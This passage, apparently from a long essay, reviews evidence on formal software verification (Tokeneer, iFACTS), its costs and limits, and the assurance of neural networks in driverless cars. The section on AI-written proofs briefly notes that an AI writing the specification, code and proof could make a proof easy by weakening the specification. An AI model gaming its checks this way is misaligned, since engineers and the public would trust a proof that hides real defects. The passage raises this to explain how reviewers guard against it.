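The NSA also wanted to know whether non-experts could work this way, so it gave the software to three students for 12 weeks. None of them knew Z, and only one had used SPARK. After roughly 12 to 14 days of training, they adapted the program to run on real hardware and added a keypad and a password, updating the specification, design and proofs as they went. Tests of their work found no defects. Randolph Johnson of the NSA concluded that the method had "a reasonable learning curve", but the students had a finished example to copy and experts to email. The 2006 paper, which Johnson co-wrote, describes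 the learning curve as steep for many organisations.

### Two larger systems

Tokeneer was the smallest system for which Praxis had written a full Z specification, so it is weak evidence about large programs. Thomas's next example, also built by Praxis, is the secure system that issues digital certificates for the MULTOS smart-card scheme. It was ten times the size of Tokeneer, with 100,000 lines in several languages, and Praxis used SPARK only for the functions most critical to security. In the first year the customer reported three trivial defects and one error in the specification, or 0.04 faults per 1,000 lines.

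This rate is exceptionally low, but it counts only the defects one customer noticed in a year. By the same measure, Tokeneer's rate was zero until researchers looked for defects. The warranty is more persuasive. Amey (2004), a Praxis engineer, reports in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* that the company promised to fix any departure from the specification at its own expense. It could offer this because it and the customer had agreed on a specification precise enough to settle disputes.

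The largest example is iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict aircraft paths and spot conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead. It has about 250,000 lines of SPARK, and when Thomas lectured on it, it had been in full use since December 2011. The tools generated 152,927 verification conditions and proved 151,026 of them (98.76%) automatically. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, reports that the tools proved 1,701 of the remaining 1,901 once engineers had supplied extra lemmas, and that people reviewed the last 200 by hand.

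A full proof took three hours on a desktop computer costing about £2,000. After a change, the tools could reuse earlier proofs and finish in 15 minutes, so programmers could quickly find out if they had broken something. This also helps with a problem in testing, where every change to the software resets the count of failure-free hours.

These proofs covered only type safety. *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5* lists what that rules out, including crashes, buffer overflows, arithmetic overflows and division by zero. The developers wrote most of the functional specification in Z but did not prove that the code met it. A version of iFACTS that predicted every aircraft's path wrongly could still have passed all 152,927 checks, as long as the wrong answers stayed within their permitted ranges. The choice made sense for a system that must not stop working, and it shows that proof is practical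 on a large program, but it tells us much less about whether proving the predictions right would have been practical too.

### Is better also cheaper?

In his 2015 lecture, Thomas said of rigorous methods that "better can also be cheaper". The reasoning is that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. *Correctness by Construction* (Daniels, 2020) compares this with car factories around 1990. Mercedes-Benz paid technicians to find and repair defects in finished cars, while Toyota stopped the production line at the first faulty part and removed the cause. Toyota claimed to match Mercedes quality at the price of a Volkswagen.

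Amey gives several cases in which software followed the same pattern:

- CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers, cost no more to build than comparable systems and had about 0.75 faults per 1,000 lines, which was nearly ten times better.
- On the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft, the mission computer software cost a quarter of what the company had expected.
- On SHOLIS, which tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe, proof found more errors per hour of work than unit testing did.

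Nearly all of this evidence comes from Praxis, which chose which projects to publicise and staffed them with people who knew the methods well. None of the projects had a matched control group. The NSA could compare Tokeneer with an earlier version, but Praxis could learn from that version's documentation. The C-130J figure compares the actual cost with a forecast, and forecasts of software costs are often badly wrong.

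Even if we accept the figures, the saving depends on what the developers would otherwise have done. Lockheed saved money mainly because its software had to meet the aviation standard's Level A, where testing is very expensive and every late correction requires retesting. Barnes likewise argues that proof can be the cheaper way to satisfy a demanding standard. A company that would otherwise test for two weeks and leave its customers to find the remaining errors has no such testing costs to reduce. In 2017 Thomas went further, saying that these methods are faster and cheaper than the way most companies produce "averagely buggy software". The projects he cites don't establish this, because they all had unusually strict requirements, but they make it hard to argue that formal methods are always ruinously expensive.

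Amey and Barnes give different reasons why more companies don't pursue these savings, if they are real. Amey blames in-house experts, who owe their status to their skill with existing methods and whom managers consult about new ones. Barnes thinks the biggest obstacle is the shortage of dependable tools. A company that must maintain a system for 20 years needs to know that somebody will still support its proof tools, but many available tools are open-source programs without a support contract.

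### What a proof leaves out

Thomas accepts that a proved program can still do the wrong thing if its requirements are wrong. In July 2020 Peter Bishop wrote to the System Safety mailing list that correctness by construction does not guarantee that the requirements address the real problem. Thomas replied that he knew of nothing that guaranteed this, and wasn't sure it was even theoretically possible (Morgan 2020, in *Correctness by Construction*). Morgan agreed, and added that the method cannot detect an "awfully large class of errors".

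The customer required SHOLIS to keep working while somebody pulled out a circuit board and replaced it. Z has no way to express this requirement, so the specification did not cover it, and problems appeared late, during acceptance tests.

Tokeneer had a subtler problem. If the software could not read a disk containing new settings, it loaded a default set instead. Suppose a security officer wanted to shorten the time that the door stayed unlocked, and the default happened to match the new value. The officer would check that setting and see the right number, unaware that the room's closing time had also changed. Academic testers found this by generating tests from a separate model of the requirements. The program was doing what its designers had intended, so a proof against the design would not have revealed the problem.

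Formal specification can improve requirements because it forces people to make decisions that English lets them avoid. *The Use of Formal Methods* gives the example of a rule that the door shall not be shut after the horse has bolted. This leaves unclear which door the rule applies to if there are two, and whether the horse has bolted when it starts to move or only when it is out of sight. Barnes finds that much of the benefit comes from answering such questions while writing the specification, before anyone runs a tool. Amey describes a practical case, the system that warns airliners of a possible collision. An industry group tried to specify it in English but gave up because it was too complex, and the official specification is now formal.

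Someone who understands the job still has to check the answers, but most customers can't read Z. Praxis supplied English text alongside the mathematics, but Barnes admits that a customer who reads only the English loses the precision. Praxis was lucky on Tokeneer because the customer had a Z expert.

Another objection is that a compiler may translate a proved program wrongly, or the processor may not behave as the compiler assumes. The chapter *The Use of Formal Methods* lists both dangers and proposes requiring developers to show that the design meets the requirements, the source code meets the design, and the machine code matches the source. Where nobody can show the last of these, tests on the real hardware have to cover it. These tests exercise the compiler, processor and program together but, like any tests, only sample their behaviour. Thomas belonged to the group that helped draw up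 the chapter's list of formal techniques mature enough for industry.

### When AI writes the proofs

When Thomas made his case, skilled people had to write the code, the annotations and any proofs that the tools could not find. AI systems can now do much of this work, including long machine-checked proofs. Proof suits them well because a separate checker rejects a proof if any step fails, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The AI can make many bad attempts without putting the final program at risk. A team that asks an AI for ordinary code and then tests it has no comparable protection. In the AI repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, many of the programs shared a geometrical mistake that a proof against a correct specification would have exposed.

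The effort figures for Tokeneer give a rough idea of how much money AI could save. Coding and proof took 29% of the effort. If AI had done that work, the design and the support software at no cost, the project would have saved 156 of its 260 days. The other 104 days went on management, requirements, specification, system tests and acceptance. AI can help with those too, but people have to decide what they want the system to do.

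AI may help only modestly with proofs of type safety, since the iFACTS tools proved nearly 99% of their conditions without language models. It could help much more with proofs that the code met its functional specification, which the iFACTS team did not attempt. Such proofs need more human ingenuity, and the effort involved has been a good reason to prove less. As that effort falls, engineers can prove more of what users care about, provided that somebody has specified it.

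Much of the difficulty therefore moves to the specification. Mathematicians usually agree on the statement of a theorem before anyone tries to prove it, but a software team has to write its own statement, and a careless one is easy to satisfy. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. People quickly spot this gap in a sorting program but could easily miss a similar one in 100 pages of Z. Hickey's comparison of five AI-written drawing programs exposed gaps even in a very long specification.

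The risk is greater if the same AI writes the specification, the code and the proof, because it can make a hard proof easy by weakening the specification. A team can guard against this by having people approve the specification first and then preventing the AI from changing it. AI can also help the reviewers by translating the notation into English or by producing examples of behaviour that the specification allows. An example in which the sorting program returns an empty list would alert a customer who had never seen Z to the mistake.

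## Driverless cars and machine learning as systems that resist proof

A team can correct a careless specification of a sorting program, because everyone agrees on what sorting means. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can define a pedestrian mathematically in terms of the numbers a camera produces. Engineers therefore use machine learning, in which the software adjusts itself until its answers match the labels on the many examples they give it.

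*Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas, 2017) described the most common kind of learned system, the neural network. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results with one further number, and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. Training changes the weights. An engineer can read every weight in a trained network and still not know why it mistook a cyclist for a signpost. Thomas quoted Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Thomas also listed problems that the Royal Society had called unsolved in 2017, including how to verify such systems and how to explain their results to users. He expected companies to use such systems long before anyone could show that they were safe.

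Thomas's forecast about AI's abilities has held up less well. In 2018 Thomas, who was born in 1948, predicted that AI would one day do everything a human can, "but not in my lifetime". By late 2026 AI systems still did not match people at everything, but they had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress made his timescale much harder to defend.

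### Why the usual evidence is missing

A neural network that recognises pedestrians does not easily meet any of Thomas's three criteria for correct software, though he did not apply them to neural networks in these lectures. The first requires an unambiguous statement of what the software must do, but the developers have only examples. The second covers all possible inputs, but even a huge collection of photographs is a tiny fraction of what a camera might record. The third requires evidence that outsiders can check. In a conventional program, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but no particular weights in a network correspond to "stop for pedestrians".

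The aviation industry's tests don't help much with neural networks either. Kemp (2018) explains in *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence* that aircraft developers derive their tests from a formal statement of requirements and check that the tests exercise every decision in the program. A neural network's code contains almost no such decisions. It does the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can exercise nearly every line.

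Engineers could still use SPARK to prove that the program running the neural network never divides by zero or reads the wrong part of memory. This proof would be useful, but a car controlled by the program could still hit somebody.

Updates are a further problem. In his lecture *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?*, Thomas (2017) expected a driverless car to contain well over 100 million lines of software and to need updates about as often as an office computer. He warned that new software could invalidate all the testing done before the car got its licence. Retraining a network makes this worse because it may change every weight at once, so the old evidence no longer holds for any part of the network.

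### How many miles would be enough?

Thomas suggested that, to license a new model of driverless car, its maker could be required to show with 99% confidence that it was at least as safe as an average human driver on all roads and in all conditions. He took the death rate for human drivers as 1.8 per billion miles. He didn't calculate how far the cars would have to drive to show this, but the 4.6/r rule for failure-free hours also applies to miles. Dividing 4.6 by 1.8 gives about 2.6 billion miles without a death.

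Many good cars would fail that test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 1% chance of covering 2.6 billion miles without killing anyone. A car twice as safe would have a 10% chance, and one ten times as safe about 63%. If one death occurred, the maker would need about 3.7 billion miles in total to reach 99% confidence.

Thomas admitted that his road statistics were hard to reconcile. The figure of 1.8 comes from a chart comparing car travel with walking, cycling and motorcycling, so it appears to count people who died in cars but not pedestrians hit by cars. His lecture slides instead give two to three fatal accidents per billion miles.

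He also quoted a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used a 95% confidence level and the American rate of about 10.9 deaths per billion miles, which includes deaths of people outside the car.

| Human benchmark | Miles without a death, 95% confidence | Miles without a death, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 deaths per billion miles (Thomas's text) | 1.7 billion | 2.6 billion |
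| 2 to 3 fatal accidents per billion miles (Thomas's slides) | 1 to 1.5 billion | 1.5 to 2.3 billion |
| 10.9 deaths per billion miles (RAND) | 275 million | 420 million |

In a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 117 years to cover 2.6 billion. Showing that a car is modestly better than a human driver takes far longer, because testers must distinguish two similar rates.

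Thomas reported that Google's test cars had covered 424,331 miles on public roads by late 2015, and that the automation had disengaged 341 times, or about once every 1,240 miles.

### The record on the road

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. In 2015, British roads had 1,730 deaths, 22,144 serious injuries and 186,189 casualties of all kinds. A tester who counts every casualty therefore has about 100 times as many events to work with as one who counts only deaths.

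The American company Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven enough miles to make use of this. By the end of September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and it had to estimate the human rate from police and insurance records that miss some crashes.

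The same mileage is too low to show much about deaths. Human drivers would cause only one or two deaths in 127 million miles at the American rate, and probably none at Thomas's British rate. A driverless fleet could be twice as deadly as human drivers, or half as deadly, and have the same record so far. A low rate of serious injury is a good reason to expect few deaths, but some kinds of failure might be rare and unusually lethal.

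Waymo's miles also come mostly from warm American cities that the company had mapped in detail. Thomas noted that most fatal accidents in Britain happen on rural roads, and we can't predict from Waymo's record how the same cars would behave on a Welsh lane in the snow. The company also changed its software many times during that driving, so the total combines miles driven by many versions.

Thomas assumed that it would be impractical to ban driverless cars from snow, heavy rain or single-track roads, so they would have to be safe everywhere before they were licensed. Companies instead ran taxis only in places and weather they had chosen. He correctly predicted that driverless cars would carry passengers before anyone had proved them safe enough, but he expected these to be "Level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere. The cars that arrived were Level 4, which can drive themselves only in known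 conditions.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) reports that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had to suspend its service in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries. But if Waymo's figures are roughly right, requiring 2.6 billion miles of driving before the first passenger would have prevented many fewer injuries than the cars have since avoided. Only public roads can supply that many realistic miles, so a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept while the evidence accumulates.

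British regulators were poorly placed to decide this when Thomas lectured. Kemp pointed out that approval of a new car involved testing about a dozen prototypes against technical rules for parts such as brakes and lights, and that the software faced no equivalent of a driving test. He complained that the government had chosen not to set up a regulator for autonomous vehicles. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the one in Thomas's test, which used the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

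### "AI doesn't change that"

In June 2023, members of the System Safety mailing list discussed what would become of their methods as neural networks replaced conventional code. Les Chambers, an engineer, thought safety functions, verification and code reviews were all "gone". He proposed building an AI that could judge whether other AIs behaved virtuously.

Bertrand Ricque, a standards expert at the French company Safran, objected in the same thread that nobody could list every dangerous situation a network might meet, because the possible situations are practically infinite and any training set is finite. He had seen no car system with an error rate below about 3.3 in 1,000 on test data, and suggested postponing the debate until rates fell to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ with 99% confidence would take 460 million correctly labelled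 test examples without an error.

Thomas (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, replied in two sentences that people who create risks should have to control them adequately and provide evidence that they have done so, and that "AI doesn't change that". He did not suggest how they could get this evidence.

Chambers returned to that gap in August and asked where the standards explained how to engineer such a system safely. Ladkin (2023), in *Elephants, dinosaurs and integrating the VLA model*, cited Thomas's remark and answered that the ALARP duty still applies to developers in Britain and Australia. To meet it, they should follow the standards for their industry and IEC 61508, which the British regulator accepts as appropriate, although the courts make the final decision.

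Chambers was not satisfied and asked how anyone could prove to an auditor or a judge that a risk was ALARP when the system's behaviour came from a neural network that nobody could interpret or thoroughly validate, and that might change after delivery. Ladkin agreed that this was an interesting question. The current answer, he wrote, is that developers are "screwed" unless they can show that the network has limited scope for action, that a hazard analysis finds only acceptable risk within that scope, and that "you can't easily do any better".

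This answer requires developers to prove that the limits around the network keep the system safe, rather than prove that the network is right. Suppose a network steers a delivery robot and misreads one scene in 300. If the robot weighs ten kilograms, moves at walking pace and stops when its bumper touches something, the safety argument depends mainly on its weight, speed and bumper, which engineers know how to assess. A car on a motorway doesn't have these limits, and by Ladkin's reasoning, a developer who can't find others should not put it on the road.

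The requirement that nobody can easily do better is weak by itself. No conventional program recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does, so a developer could truthfully say that no better method was available and still be selling a dangerous car. Ruling out such a car depends mainly on the requirement that the risk be acceptable, and judging that risk requires the comparison with human drivers and the miles of driving needed to make it.

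Chambers's example supports his case less than he thought. He cited Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by the Uber car in 2018, and blamed a neural network that took no account of people crossing away from a crosswalk. American accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also made the software wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms, and were relying on a safety driver, who was not watching the road. People had made these decisions in the ordinary way and could have questioned them in a conventional hazard analysis.

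Chambers and Ladkin had much the same argument again in July 2025, in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Chambers asked how engineers could protect the public when 50 years of their methods assumed procedural code, which learned models were "inexorably" replacing. Ladkin answered that the aviation standards "are not going away" and that, as far as he knew, none of them made any provision for code written by a language model. If the standards remain unchanged, they will keep learned systems out of the most critical jobs in aviation. They give much less protection on the roads, where companies already use such systems.

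By then the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun to respond. In a 2024 technical report, quoted in *the six serving men of functional safety and artificial intelligence*, they distinguish between using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions.

Thomas appears to have written little more on how to assure learned systems. In September 2023 he recommended an article by John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York (Thomas, 2023, *Useful article on AI and safety by John McDermid*), and his 2026 post on N-version programming was about AI writing code. McDermid, Calinescu and Habli (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, take a position close to Thomas's. They argue that established safety processes still apply but need additional methods for machine learning.

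### Guarding a network instead of trusting it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops the idea of limiting what a network can do. Engineers normally need to understand almost completely any component on which safety depends, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler ones, called guards, that can overrule them.

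Chambers told the mailing list that he had worked with a guard of this kind in the 1970s. The software controlling his employer's chemical reactors had a separate "abort" program, written by a different team, that checked for known dangerous states and could override the main software, usually by shutting the reactor down. He called it primitive but very effective.

The arrangement resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pair of channels, with the network as the complex channel and the guard as the simple one that may be perfect. Assessors could again multiply the two probabilities, and the designers would not need to explain how the network worked.

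For this to work, the guard has to be simple. A reactor's guard can read temperature and pressure from ordinary instruments, and it has a safe state to move to. A car's guard can use conventional calculations to check that the planned path keeps a safe distance from every object, but it first has to locate the objects and identify which are people. That takes machine learning again, so the guard can no longer be called perfect, and it may miss the same pedestrian as the network it is guarding. The car also may not have a safe state to move to, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous.

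Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need some learned perception and look for ways to rely on it less. One is to use different kinds of sensor and network together, although Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would fail independently. Another is to divide driving into many narrow situations, such as following one vehicle along a dry, straight road in daylight. Engineers can test a network more thoroughly in a narrow situation, but the car must also reliably recognise when it has left that situation.

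Guards suit nuclear plants better than cars. Britain's nuclear regulator is also studying AI, and has published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, which the safety consultancy Adelard completed in March 2026.

### What tools can prove about a network

Researchers can now prove some properties of networks themselves, because a trained network is a large but exact formula. In many networks, each unit outputs its total, or zero if the total is negative. A toy network might have one input, x, and two such units. The first unit's total is 2x − 1, the second's is 1 − x, and the network adds their outputs. We want to prove that the result never exceeds 0.7 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

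Over that range the first unit outputs at most 0.2 and the second at most 0.6, so their sum is at most 0.8. That limit is too high to prove the property, so the tool splits the range at 0.5, where the first unit switches on. Below 0.5 the first unit outputs zero, so the answer is at most 0.6. Above 0.5 the second unit outputs at most 0.5, so the answer is at most 0.7. Together, these two limits prove the property for every value in the range, including those no tester would try.

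Each extra unit can double the number of cases to check, so a network of 300 units might have 2³⁰⁰ cases, though good tools can skip nearly all of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of that size from an experimental system that steers drones away from collisions. For example, they proved that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of distances and speeds, the network never outputs that the way is clear. Later tools can handle much larger networks.

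Katz and colleagues could state that property because the network's inputs were distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies only the brightness of each pixel, and nobody can define "a pedestrian is ahead" in those terms. Researchers usually prove only that small changes in brightness can't alter the network's answer for a particular photograph. That rules out some kinds of interference, but the original answer may be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same person taken a second later.
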